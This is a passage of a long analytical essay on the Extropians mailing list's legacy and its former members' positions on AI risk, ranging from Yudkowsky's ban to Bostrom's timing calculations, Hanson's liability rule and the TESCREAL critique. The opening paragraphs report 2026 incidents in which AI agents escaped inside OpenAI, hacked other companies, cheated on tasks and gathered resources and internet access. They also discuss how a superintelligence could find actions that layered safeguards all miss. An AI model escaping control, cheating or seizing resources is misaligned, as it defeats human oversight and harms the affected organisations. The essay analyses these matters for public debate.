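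The book brought the argument to a much larger audience. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January, and that its admirers range from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon. They also describe a bad year for AI safety, in which AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July, and groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access.

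These incidents support the claim about wrong goals, because nobody had asked the agents to do any of this. They are weaker evidence that everyone will die, since people could investigate the agents and stop them. Yudkowsky would answer that people can't count on stopping a system much smarter than themselves.

His opponents in the debate preferred what they called the "Swiss cheese" model, which combines several safeguards with holes in different places. If four safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one dangerous action in 10,000 gets through. But that calculation suits accidents better than deliberate escapes, because a superintelligence that wanted to get out would look for an action that all four safeguards miss, and their failures would then be related. This is the best objection to the model, although it applies only if the AI is trying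 to escape and understands the safeguards well.

### Dai and the problems nobody notices

Wei Dai also thinks people need more time, but he worries about failures that are harder to see. In November 2025 he published a LessWrong post called "Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems". A legible problem is one that company leaders and governments can recognise, so they probably won't release an AI until someone has solved it. They may release an AI with an illegible problem because they don't realise anything is wrong.

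Dai concluded that work on the most obvious safety problems could have little value or even do harm, much as speeding up AI itself could. For example, if an AI sometimes threatens its users and also reasons badly about ethics, the company will notice the threats and hold the AI back. If researchers then fix only the threats, the company will release it sooner, still reasoning badly about ethics.

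The argument depends on obvious and hidden problems being fairly separate. Research on an obvious problem may also produce tools for finding hidden ones, and an obvious problem can still be deadly if a careless company ignores it. The concern fits his doubts in 2012 about the sanity of a future Friendly AI team. Unlike Yudkowsky, he is not known to have taken part in political campaigning.

### Bostrom's risky operation

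In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease considering a bypass operation, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the disease will be fatal if left untreated. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure ageing and most diseases.

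His first calculation compares building it immediately with never building it. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If a successful superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live about 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average life when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

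This holds for any risk below about 97%. That limit is so high mostly because of the assumed lifespan of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

Bostrom then asks how long people should wait if safety research is reducing the danger. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of people die each year. If the risk of disaster starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting for the first year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. The 2.5% who die that year had only a 50% chance of benefiting, so their deaths offset about 1.25 points of that gain. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk reaches 20%, after roughly nine years. If the risk started at 10%, it would be best not to wait at all.

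Bostrom finds that the best delay to superintelligence is usually less than ten years. It is shorter when safety research is very fast, because the danger soon passes, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. People who care less about the distant future should generally wait longer, unless they expect life after superintelligence to be much better. In many of the cases he considers, he recommends quickly reaching the point where superintelligence is possible, then pausing briefly before full use. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

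Yudkowsky made a very similar argument for haste as a young man. Tim Freeman replied to him in 1996 that a delay is a small loss compared with losing the whole future. That reply also applies to Bostrom's calculations, which count only the people alive today. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that a very long delay could be right if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely.

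In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he told readers not to fixate on the numbers and said that other important factors would affect the best date. A commenter on the forum, evidently him, replied that he would not necessarily endorse this way of looking at the question once everything was taken into account. The commenter also accepted that people care about more than their own lifespans. They want their children to have happy lives, which favours waiting, and they want the same for their parents, which favours hurrying.

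In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still called the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. "Accelerating" is a little unfair, since the paper also recommends a pause. But Häggström is right to worry about the paper's effect, because a company in a hurry could easily quote the 97% and leave out the qualifications.

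### Sandberg is uncertain, and Drexler belongs elsewhere

Sandberg commented on a draft of Bostrom's paper, but he doesn't necessarily agree with it. Mindplex reports that the participants other than Yudkowsky stressed the danger of not building AI and preferred layers of safeguards. This places Sandberg nearer to Bostrom than to Yudkowsky, though the article doesn't include a risk estimate from him. He and Yudkowsky each thought they might have invented the example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, which Bostrom made famous.

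Eric Drexler has a different disagreement with Yudkowsky. Ough describes him as approaching questions like an engineer, starting with a blueprint, and his work on AI fits the description. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Bostrom's institute, he argued that people could get superhuman abilities from a collection of services, none of which had long-term goals of its own. One program might design a drug, another check its safety and a third plan the factory. In a November 2025 essay, "Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything", he argued that people expect an intelligent machine to want to survive because every other intelligent thing they know evolved. Training selects programs for doing their tasks, and they may do them well without caring whether they continue to exist.

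Drexler is therefore closer to Hanson than to Bostrom. He mainly questions whether anyone has to build the kind of machine that creates a high risk, rather than accepting that risk for the sake of the dying.

A problem for Drexler's view is that people want machines that can carry out long projects unsupervised, and companies are already selling them. The incidents of 2026 are also awkward for it, because many separate programs with assigned tasks worked together and sought resources that nobody had given them. Drexler could reply that these systems were badly designed, but he would then need to explain how to get everyone to use the safer design.

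### Hanson's fines for near misses

Robin Hanson still makes much the same objection he made in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. In "AI Risk, Again", published on Overcoming Bias in 2023, he argued that the usual story of disaster requires a series of unlikely events, in which an AI improves itself far faster than its rivals, its goals change drastically, and its owners fail to notice or stop it.

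Hanson also thinks that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. People in the past would have hated many of today's values, and he sees AIs as another kind of descendant whose values will differ from their ancestors'. This is a good reply to anyone who simply wants the future to keep present customs, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky, who fears that the machines will kill everyone now alive and may care about nothing a person could recognise as valuable.

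Hanson doesn't oppose every precaution. In another post from 2023, "Foom Liability", he proposed that companies pay extra damages when an AI causes harm in a way that resembles the start of a disaster:

damages = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

*H* is the ordinary value of the harm, *M* and *F* are numbers set by law, and *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include an AI deceiving people, improving itself and stealing property. If *M* is zero, *F* is 2 and three signs contributed to $1 million of harm, the company pays $8 million.

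Hanson wanted to charge companies heavily for smaller accidents and make them buy insurance, because no court could collect damages after an accident that killed everyone. This would give companies a reason to be careful without a government having to decide which research is safe. It works only if smaller accidents come before the fatal one, and Yudkowsky and Hanson have never agreed on whether they would.

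### More and the proactionary principle

Max More applies his proactionary principle to AI. The principle is to count what would be lost by restricting a technology and to presume that people should be free to innovate, so those who want a restriction must justify it.

In 2023 More wrote an essay on "existential opportunity", in which he borrowed a list of eight conditions for an AI disaster, including that the AI be really intelligent, able to act in the world, uncontrollable and deceptive. If all eight must hold and each has a 50% chance, the risk is only about 0.4%.

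In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) objected that AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, including through design flaws, hackers and unexpected interactions between several AIs. Each additional way raises the total risk. If there are four independent ways, each with a 5% chance, the risk of at least one catastrophe is about 19%.

More replied three days later that he had been uneasy about multiplying and had ended up using his list of obstacles without doing so. He agreed that Wood's approach made sense for AI risks in general, but still thought that obstacles were mostly the right way to judge the scenario "doomers" feared. Even there, simple multiplication is misleading because the conditions are related. An AI that is deceptive and improves itself is also more likely to be uncontrollable.

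More also denied that he wanted AI as fast as possible. He wanted to hold its makers and users responsible through existing liability law, product recalls, contracts and insurance. He mainly opposed a central government department for AI, because he thought regulators usually become too restrictive or too friendly with the companies they oversee, and he gave the American nuclear regulator as an example.

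Wood answered that people can learn by trial and error when a failure causes limited harm, but not when it could ruin everyone. Bostrom made the same point about existential risks in 2002. Ordinary liability law doesn't solve this problem, though Hanson's extra damages would partly solve it.

More's recent doubts about the technology complicate his position. In 2025 he published two essays in *Extropic Thoughts*, "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in August. In his conversation with Prisco, he doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the immediate future, and he expected rules and habits to slow the adoption of new technology. Yet in the January 2026 debate he argued that failing to use AGI was itself a mortal danger, because everyone is dying of old age and AGI could help.

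Someone can hold both views, but they weaken each other. If superintelligence is far off, banning it would save few lives now and cost few. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 make More's doubts about its pace look less convincing, though they don't show that AI will soon cure ageing.

### Metzger goes to Washington

Perry Metzger, who started the Extropians list, has become the most conventional political campaigner of the group. Alliance for the Future's *About Us* page lists him as board chairman and describes the organisation as a Washington non-profit formed to oppose "the escalating panic around AI". The page also lists him as founder and chief executive of an unnamed AI startup, so he has a business interest in AI rules as well as a political one.

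In a letter of 28 May 2025 published by Alliance for the Future (2025), Metzger urged Senate leaders to keep a House-passed provision that would block new state laws on AI. He wrote that states were considering more than a thousand AI bills and that companies would face conflicting rules. General laws on consumer protection, civil rights and public safety would still apply, which is close to More's preference for existing law.

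Metzger called the block temporary, but the House bill set it at ten years. The Senate removed the block in July by 99 votes to 1. Metzger, a self-described "Market Anarchist," was asking the federal government to overrule the states, but the result would have been fewer laws. The letter is about regulation and contains nothing about extinction, so it is poor evidence of how dangerous Metzger thinks AI is.

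### The accelerationists and the word "extropy"

Metzger's board includes Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism ("e/acc"), a movement that began in 2022 and wants technology to advance faster. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* contrasts e/acc followers, who think people learn only by doing, with AI safety campaigners, who put avoiding risk first. Max More had drawn nearly the same contrast between his principle and the precautionary principle almost twenty years earlier. Verdon named his AI hardware company Extropic. Accelerationists also took up the extropians' contrast between growth and entropy, but they tend to treat it as a law of physics, whereas the Extropy Institute used it as a metaphor. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a 2023 post on Prisco's site, welcomed the movement. In a November 2024 summary that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, More wrote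 that e/acc had "unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism" and that its followers misunderstood how it differed from transhumanism. He criticised its advice to "follow the will of the universe", but judged the movement "more right than wrong" and suggested his own version, devoted to extending lives.

### Two people building it

Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg knew people in the Extropians' circle but were not known as regulars on the list. Both have spent their careers trying to build general AI.

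Goertzel wants AGI sooner. In October 2025 he answered Yudkowsky and Soares with an essay, "Why 'Everyone Dies' Gets AGI All Wrong". He accepted that a highly intelligent mind could have terrible goals, but argued that people won't pick one at random from all possible minds, and that its values will depend on how they design it, what it does and how they treat it. He therefore wants many people to develop AGI on an open, decentralised network, so that no company or government controls it. Yudkowsky could agree that training affects an AI's values and still doubt that anyone knows how to instil the right ones. A decentralised network would also make a dangerous AI much harder to switch off.

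Legg takes the danger more seriously than Goertzel does, but has kept building AI. In 2023 he signed the one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 DeepMind launched an institute to discuss what should happen after AGI, which the company considers close. The institute's subjects include safety and how to give everyone a stake in the economic growth (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

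Legg uses "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of this arriving before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported that month in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. His forecast has changed little from 2011, when he told a LessWrong interviewer that the chance of human-level AI by 2028 was 50%.

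### What they disagree about

The table gives each person's latest traceable position:

| Person | Position | Main reason | Political action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2026) | Ban superintelligence worldwide | Nobody can control what it will want | Campaigns for a treaty |
| Dai (2025) | Take more time | Leaders will miss the subtler problems | None known |
| Bostrom (2026) | Often worth a high risk, perhaps after a short pause | People alive now will die without it | None known |
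| Sandberg (2026) | Probably near Bostrom | Layers of safeguards may be enough | None known |
| Drexler (2025) | Build services instead of one powerful agent | Intelligence doesn't require a will to survive | None known |
| Hanson (2023) | No ban, but extra damages for near misses | A sudden takeover is unlikely | Proposed a liability rule |
| More (2026) | Keep developing AI under existing law | Ageing kills everyone, and regulators do harm | Argues against a central AI agency |
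| Metzger (2025) | Block new state AI laws | Conflicting rules would hold back innovation | Chairs a lobby group |
| Goertzel (2025) | Build AGI faster, on open networks | Its upbringing will shape its values | Promotes decentralised AI |
| Legg (2026) | Build AGI and prepare for it | It is probably close | Signed the 2023 statement |

The most important disagreement between Yudkowsky and Bostrom is about whether people can control an AI's values. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is almost certain with present methods. If he is right, the risk is above Bostrom's limit of 97%, and AI should not be built now even by Bostrom's first calculation. So the two could agree about the value of saving people from ageing and still disagree completely about what to do.

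The disagreement is only partly about the speed of progress. Legg expects AGI very soon, as Yudkowsky fears, but Legg is building it and Yudkowsky wants to stop him. Slow progress would strengthen Hanson's and More's case, because courts and companies would have time to learn from smaller accidents.

Bostrom's paper differs from his earlier work mainly in the weight it gives to people dying now. In 2003 he was concerned with the enormous number of people who might live in the future. A delay of many years could be worth accepting to secure their existence, but a patient with a year to live has good reason to disagree.

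They also disagree about whom to trust with power. More and Metzger fear what governments would do with control over AI, while Yudkowsky is willing to let two governments bomb data centres. In his 1997 exchange with Bostrom, More said he would accept a world dictatorship only temporarily and in very abnormal circumstances. Yudkowsky's treaty falls well short of a world dictatorship, but he believes such circumstances now exist.

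## How much of this the list caused

Former participants in the mailing list now disagree about almost everything to do with AI. Several writers trace that whole debate, and Bitcoin, to the list, while others treat the list as one episode in a much longer history.

### The list as the starting point

The novelist and journalist Jon Evans makes the boldest claim for the list's influence. In *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1*, Evans (2022) writes that a "teenage supergenius", Yudkowsky, joined a mailing list in the nineties, and that this "odd seed" led to effective altruism, the AI risk movement, "bizarre cults" and Bitcoin. He says the route ran "via Harry Potter", because Yudkowsky later won many readers with an online novel in which Harry thinks like a scientist. Evans updated the seven chapters in *Extropia's Children Redux* (2023), after the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency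 business.

Evans has a good case on AI risk, but the seed can't have produced Bitcoin. Finney explained electronic cash in *Extropy* more than three years before Yudkowsky's earliest known message, and Yudkowsky had no known part in b-money, bit gold or RPOW. The sentence is a teaser for a long series, so it would be unfair to hold Evans to every word. His chapter on Bitcoin makes a better argument, based on the overlap between the Extropians and the cypherpunks.

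*Bitcoin Magazine* made a similar claim in 2022, summarizing an article by Aaron van Wirdum with the line "Before they were cypherpunks, the forefathers of Bitcoin were Extropians." The order is wrong for Wei Dai, who joined the cypherpunks about three years before he joined the Extropians. Adam Back, whose puzzles Bitcoin uses, has no known link to the Extropians list.

*The Future Is Extropian*, an essay by a former administrator, probably David McFadzean, makes the broadest claim. It presents Bitcoin, AGI research, rationalism, prediction markets and "network states" (online communities that hope to govern themselves) as one lineage rather than separate inventions. It calls the list a "distributed research environment" and gives much of the credit to the way members argued. According to the essay, they criticised each other directly but in good faith, judged ideas by their clarity rather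 than the author's credentials, and were willing to change their minds, and some also carried ideas from one subject to another.

This mechanism is plausible, and there are examples of it. Hanson answered Yudkowsky's forecasts much as an economist would, and Bostrom took a figure for his simulation argument from Robert Bradbury's work on giant computers. But it describes the list at its best. At least a third of the messages in the 1999 sample came from a quarrel about religion. The author was also an insider, who met Finney through idea futures. An insider knows a lot that outsiders don't, but also has reason to think the list mattered. A published summary of the essay lists "credit-claiming" among its open questions.

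### TESCREAL and its critics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres are more interested in what the people around the list believed than in the list itself. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, they ask how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Their answer involves seven ideologies, abbreviated as TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists, in Ben Goertzel's version, look forward to people merging with technology and spreading through space. Rationalism here means the LessWrong community.

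In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build AGI grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. They think many of the eugenicists' prejudices survive among people building AGI, and that these people escape accountability by talking about "safety" and "benefiting humanity". They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test for safety, instead of a machine that is supposed to know everything. In a note on the paper, the organisation Globaia says that not everyone linked to the ideologies the paper discusses accepts all their views, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

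In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres explained that they included Extropianism in the TESCREAL acronym, although it was "mostly defunct", because it had passed its values on to the other ideologies. Torres makes a much stronger claim in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, that "everything else is downstream from Extropianism". In their view, the other ideologies either emerged from the Extropian movement or could not have developed without it.

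This is largely right for rationalism, but effective altruism is harder to fit into the account. Torres points out that, before effective altruism existed, Toby Ord co-wrote an article with Bostrom defending transhumanism and took a job at Bostrom's institute. The institute later shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. These connections are real, but Ord gave away his money because of Peter Singer's 1972 argument about the drowning child, which someone can accept without having any opinion on posthumans.

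Longtermism is also an awkward case. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* (2023), Torres and R.U. Sirius, a writer who knew the transhumanist scene well, discussed how little they had heard of longtermist ideas among transhumanists between 2007 and 2010. Bostrom had published the main argument in 2003, but it evidently didn't spread through the movement in the way a simple family tree would suggest. Torres reports in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026) having been an active member of the later communities from 2009 to 2019, which means Torres joined three years after the Extropy Institute closed.

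Critics mostly object to the way the acronym lumps people together. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that these people have something in common. A medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats arguing would notice how much they agree on, such as elections and the right to criticise rulers. Similarly, Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen disagree about whether to build AI, but both assume that human minds aren't special and that the future will soon get very strange. Brennan objects, however, that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

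Torres replies by comparing Yudkowsky with the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon. The only significant difference Torres finds is that Yudkowsky wants a superintelligence to share human values. Torres says both men want posthumans to spread across the universe. Torres imagines a map of ideologies on a wall, where the seven look separate close up but merge into one spot from across the room.

Whether Yudkowsky and Verdon belong in the same group depends on the question. Torres is probably right that they have similar hopes for the distant future. But they disagree about whether governments should ban advanced AI systems or leave their development alone, and that matters a great deal to a government deciding what to do about AI this year.

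Torres has also changed the definition of a TESCREAList. In 2023 it covered anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies", but it now requires a belief that people ought to create posthumans. This is a clear improvement, since a person can have social links to two communities without sharing their beliefs. But the new definition makes Torres's statement that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley holds the worldview harder to believe. One reader guessed that fewer than 20% of employees at technology companies were transhumanists, though neither Torres nor the reader cited a survey.

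Some of the opposition comes from the left. James Hughes, the historian of the movement's factions, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, appeared on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). Their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" accuses the critics of treating loosely connected philosophies as a plot, and calls for a left-wing futurism. Hughes's career is evidence against treating transhumanism as essentially libertarian.

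Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the shared beliefs, the list may have caused little, because people can also hold similar views from reading the same books. Torres traces the eugenic ideas to earlier figures such as Julian Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. By that account, the Extropians passed on a tradition that was already decades old.

### Longer histories

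*A history of transhumanism* (Bohan, 2018) starts with the Scientific Revolution and doesn't reach the modern transhumanist movements until the second of its three parts. Her thesis makes the Extropians look like organisers of existing ideas. Jim McClellan had the same impression in the Observer in 1995, where he listed their ingredients: Ayn Rand, Hayek, Nietzsche, chaos theory, comic books, science fiction, cryonics and "assorted weird sciences".

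The astrophysicist Adam Becker's 2025 book *More Everything Forever* attacks Silicon Valley's plans for the future. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* quotes him on an "ideology of technological salvation" among investors and executives. Torres says Becker came up with this idea before seeing their work with Gebru. That is decent evidence that the outlook exists, but an executive could have picked it up from a novel as easily as from a former Extropian. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, also from 2025, is a biography of Sam Altman, so it is mainly about founders, investors and OpenAI.

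### Four tests

People who say that the list caused something can mean several different things. Four questions help to separate them:

1. Did the people involved meet through the list?
2. Did the idea appear there first?
3. Do they credit the list?
4. Would much the same thing probably have happened without it?

The last question matters most, and nobody can answer it by observation. Answers to the others provide evidence, but each has a weakness. The archive from before July 1996 is missing, so nobody can tell what appeared on the list first in those years. People may thank the list only out of politeness, and those embarrassed by their old messages have a motive to give it less credit than it deserves.

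| | Met there? | Idea there first? | Credit the list? | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | Unclear for the three founders | No, though Yudkowsky argued for it there | Partly: he called the list the "parent" of his Singularitarian list | Possibly, but later |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Bostrom and Sandberg knew each other from this circle | No known sign of it | Bostrom thanked individual participants in his papers | An Oxford institute on the future, probably; one about extinction, less likely |
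| LessWrong | Hanson and Yudkowsky, apparently yes | Some of the AI arguments, yes; the research on bias, no | No clear statement known | Probably not in this form |
| Bitcoin | No sign of it | No | No: the paper cites b-money and Hashcash | Probably, through the cypherpunks |

The strongest case for the list's influence is LessWrong. Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing on the list within days of Yudkowsky's earliest known message, and former participants wrote 43 of the first 48 posts on the blog from which LessWrong grew. The two men could have met at a Foresight gathering instead, but a few conversations at conferences would have been a poor substitute for ten years of written argument. The blog's official subject, systematic errors of judgement, did not originate on the list. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had been studying such errors since the early 1970s.

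The evidence that the list led to the Singularity Institute is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky already wanted to create something smarter than people when he wrote his earliest known message, so he probably joined the list with that aim. The list gave him critics, readers and a small non-profit to ask for advice. He still needed the Atkinses' money, and it's unclear where he met them.

James Martin's gift and a tip from a colleague at Oxford made Bostrom's institute possible. The list helped Bostrom himself by introducing him to some of the people who later commented on his papers and at least one person he hired.

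Bitcoin does worst on these tests. Several of the people behind its forerunners were on the list, but they did the relevant work elsewhere. The same tests also help with other proposed causes, such as the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers. Mindplex's *Bitcoin Whitepaper* points out that Satoshi Nakamoto sent out the paper 46 days after the collapse, and calls the timing impeccable. The collapse may have helped Bitcoin find users, but it can't have inspired the design, because Satoshi had emailed Adam Back weeks earlier, in August 2008.

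### Where else the worry about AI came from

The British statistician I. J. Good published the central idea in 1965, in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good had therefore covered both halves of the later debate, runaway improvement and the difficulty of control, 31 years before Yudkowsky posted anything.

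In a 1993 paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He considered locking up the machine or building rules into it, but doubted that either would work. Yudkowsky considered and rejected both remedies in 2001. More and Vita-More's anthology prints Vinge's essay before the Extropians' discussion of it, which is the order in which they were written.

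Even without Vinge or the Extropians, others worried about machines replacing people. Around 1992 Paul Fernhout, a graduate student in ecology and evolution, wrote an essay on whether "mind children" would make people obsolete. When he posted it online years later as *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?* (Fernhout, 2008), he said he hadn't known the term "singularity" when he wrote it. He had expected the problem to be 5,000 to 500,000 years away. His title echoes Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, so he probably didn't come to the idea entirely on his own.

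In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) gives the Extropians' circle a larger role, arguing that AI safety began as a branch of existential risk studies, which grew out of the TESCREAL movement. According to Torres, Bostrom and Yudkowsky couldn't accept a ban on dangerous technologies like the one Bill Joy proposed, because without those technologies there would be no posthuman future. So they set out to make superintelligence safe.

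Torres's claim explains the early field well, including the otherwise odd fact that the people most afraid of superintelligence were also planning to build it. It is much less convincing as a description of the field in 2026. Yudkowsky now campaigns for a ban, whatever he hopes for afterwards, and many people who fear AI have no wish to become posthuman. Torres partly allows for this by limiting the claim to AI safety "as traditionally conceived".

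People would almost certainly be arguing about AI risk today even if the list had never existed. Academic researchers had their own reasons to think about it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of their standard AI textbook, published in 1995, by asking what would happen if the field succeeded. More importantly, academics developed the neural networks behind modern AI, with no obvious contribution from the Extropians. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading figures in that work, became much more worried in 2023 after seeing what language models could do.

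The more likely effect was on timing. Because of a few former participants, a small group had spent more than ten years on the subject before most AI researchers took any interest. The group had terms, papers, institutes and a bestselling book ready when the technology arrived. It also influenced people who then built the technology. Torres reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went into AI partly because of Yudkowsky and Kurzweil, though only Yudkowsky is known to have posted on the list.

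The early institutes also depended on donors. Peter Thiel funded the Singularity Institute and was an early investor in DeepMind, as was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Truthdig notes that Tallinn also helped start Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. He took up the cause around 2009 after reading Yudkowsky's essays, so the list may have influenced him indirectly, but his fortune came from Skype. Effective altruism later brought in far more money, including most of the funding for Bostrom's institute.

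The case that Foresight caused what followed is nearly as strong as the case for the list. Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom each prepared important early work there or for its gatherings. A historian who started with Foresight could tell much the same story as Evans, with many of the same people, but the Extropians would play a smaller part.

### Seven names out of 2,000

About 2,000 people posted on the old list after July 1996. The encyclopaedia's list of notable members includes seven who count as participants, or about one in every 290 people who posted: Assange, Bostrom, Dai, Finney, Hanson, Szabo and Yudkowsky. Histories of the list are mostly about these seven, and none explains how the list affected Spudboy100, the most active poster in the 1999 sample.

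Writers also chose the names after they knew how things had turned out. The well-known people Goertzel named in *The Extropian Creed* in 2000 included Moravec and Drexler but none of the seven, although he already knew Yudkowsky. Someone writing the history that year would have described a movement of roboticists and nanotechnologists. If AI had stalled and Bitcoin had failed, today's histories would probably feature other participants and might be just as persuasive.

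People also joined because they already cared about these subjects. Hanson had invented idea futures before the list existed, and Finney had worked on PGP before he wrote for *Extropy*. If one in 300 technically trained people online in the 1990s would have become well known anyway, a list with 2,000 authors would include about seven such people even if nobody learned anything from it. The true rate is unknown, but the example shows that the number of famous participants is not by itself evidence of the list's influence.

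In *The Origin of Tech Species*, a conversation between two journalists, Elmo Keep and James Douglas note that there were comparatively few mailing lists in the early nineties, so it isn't surprising that many such people chose the same one. Keep still finds it unusual where so many of them ended up. Douglas is warier, and mentions Umberto Eco's novel *Foucault's Pendulum*, in which a man hunting for a conspiracy invents one so convincing that its believers come after him.

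Selection can explain why clever people were in the same place, but not what they took from each other. Bostrom's simulation paper contains Bradbury's figure, and Yudkowsky rebuilt his argument for fast progress after Hanson criticised the first version. Such evidence is much stronger than a list of names because it shows what changed and who caused it.

### What another list could show

The cypherpunks list is the obvious comparison, since it started about a year later and attracted similar people. Keep credits it with both Bitcoin and WikiLeaks. Assange, Dai, Finney and Szabo were also cypherpunks, so four of the seven names could be credited to that list. The other three, Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky, became known for work on AI risk, prediction and rationality. Any separate effect of the Extropians list is most likely to be in those fields. But the cypherpunks had gathered to talk about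 cryptography, so the contrast may show only that people became known for the subjects they already liked.

A fairer comparison would use people who had the same interests but used a different forum, such as those who discussed nanotechnology on Usenet in the same years. Researchers could pick names at random from both archives and find out what each person was doing before joining and twenty years later. If similar shares of both groups went on to work on AI risk, the Extropians list probably did little more than collect people who were already heading that way. If more of the Extropians did so, and they had taken up the subject only after joining, that would be much stronger evidence that the list influenced them.

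Counting famous people would not settle the matter, because there are too few of them. Suppose the other list had the same number of authors and produced three well-known people to the Extropians' seven. Even if both lists were equally likely to produce them, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. A random sample of 200 Extropians would contain, on average, fewer than one of the seven. Researchers would need to count something more common, such as programmers who moved into AI after joining, or people who later worked with someone they first argued with on the list.
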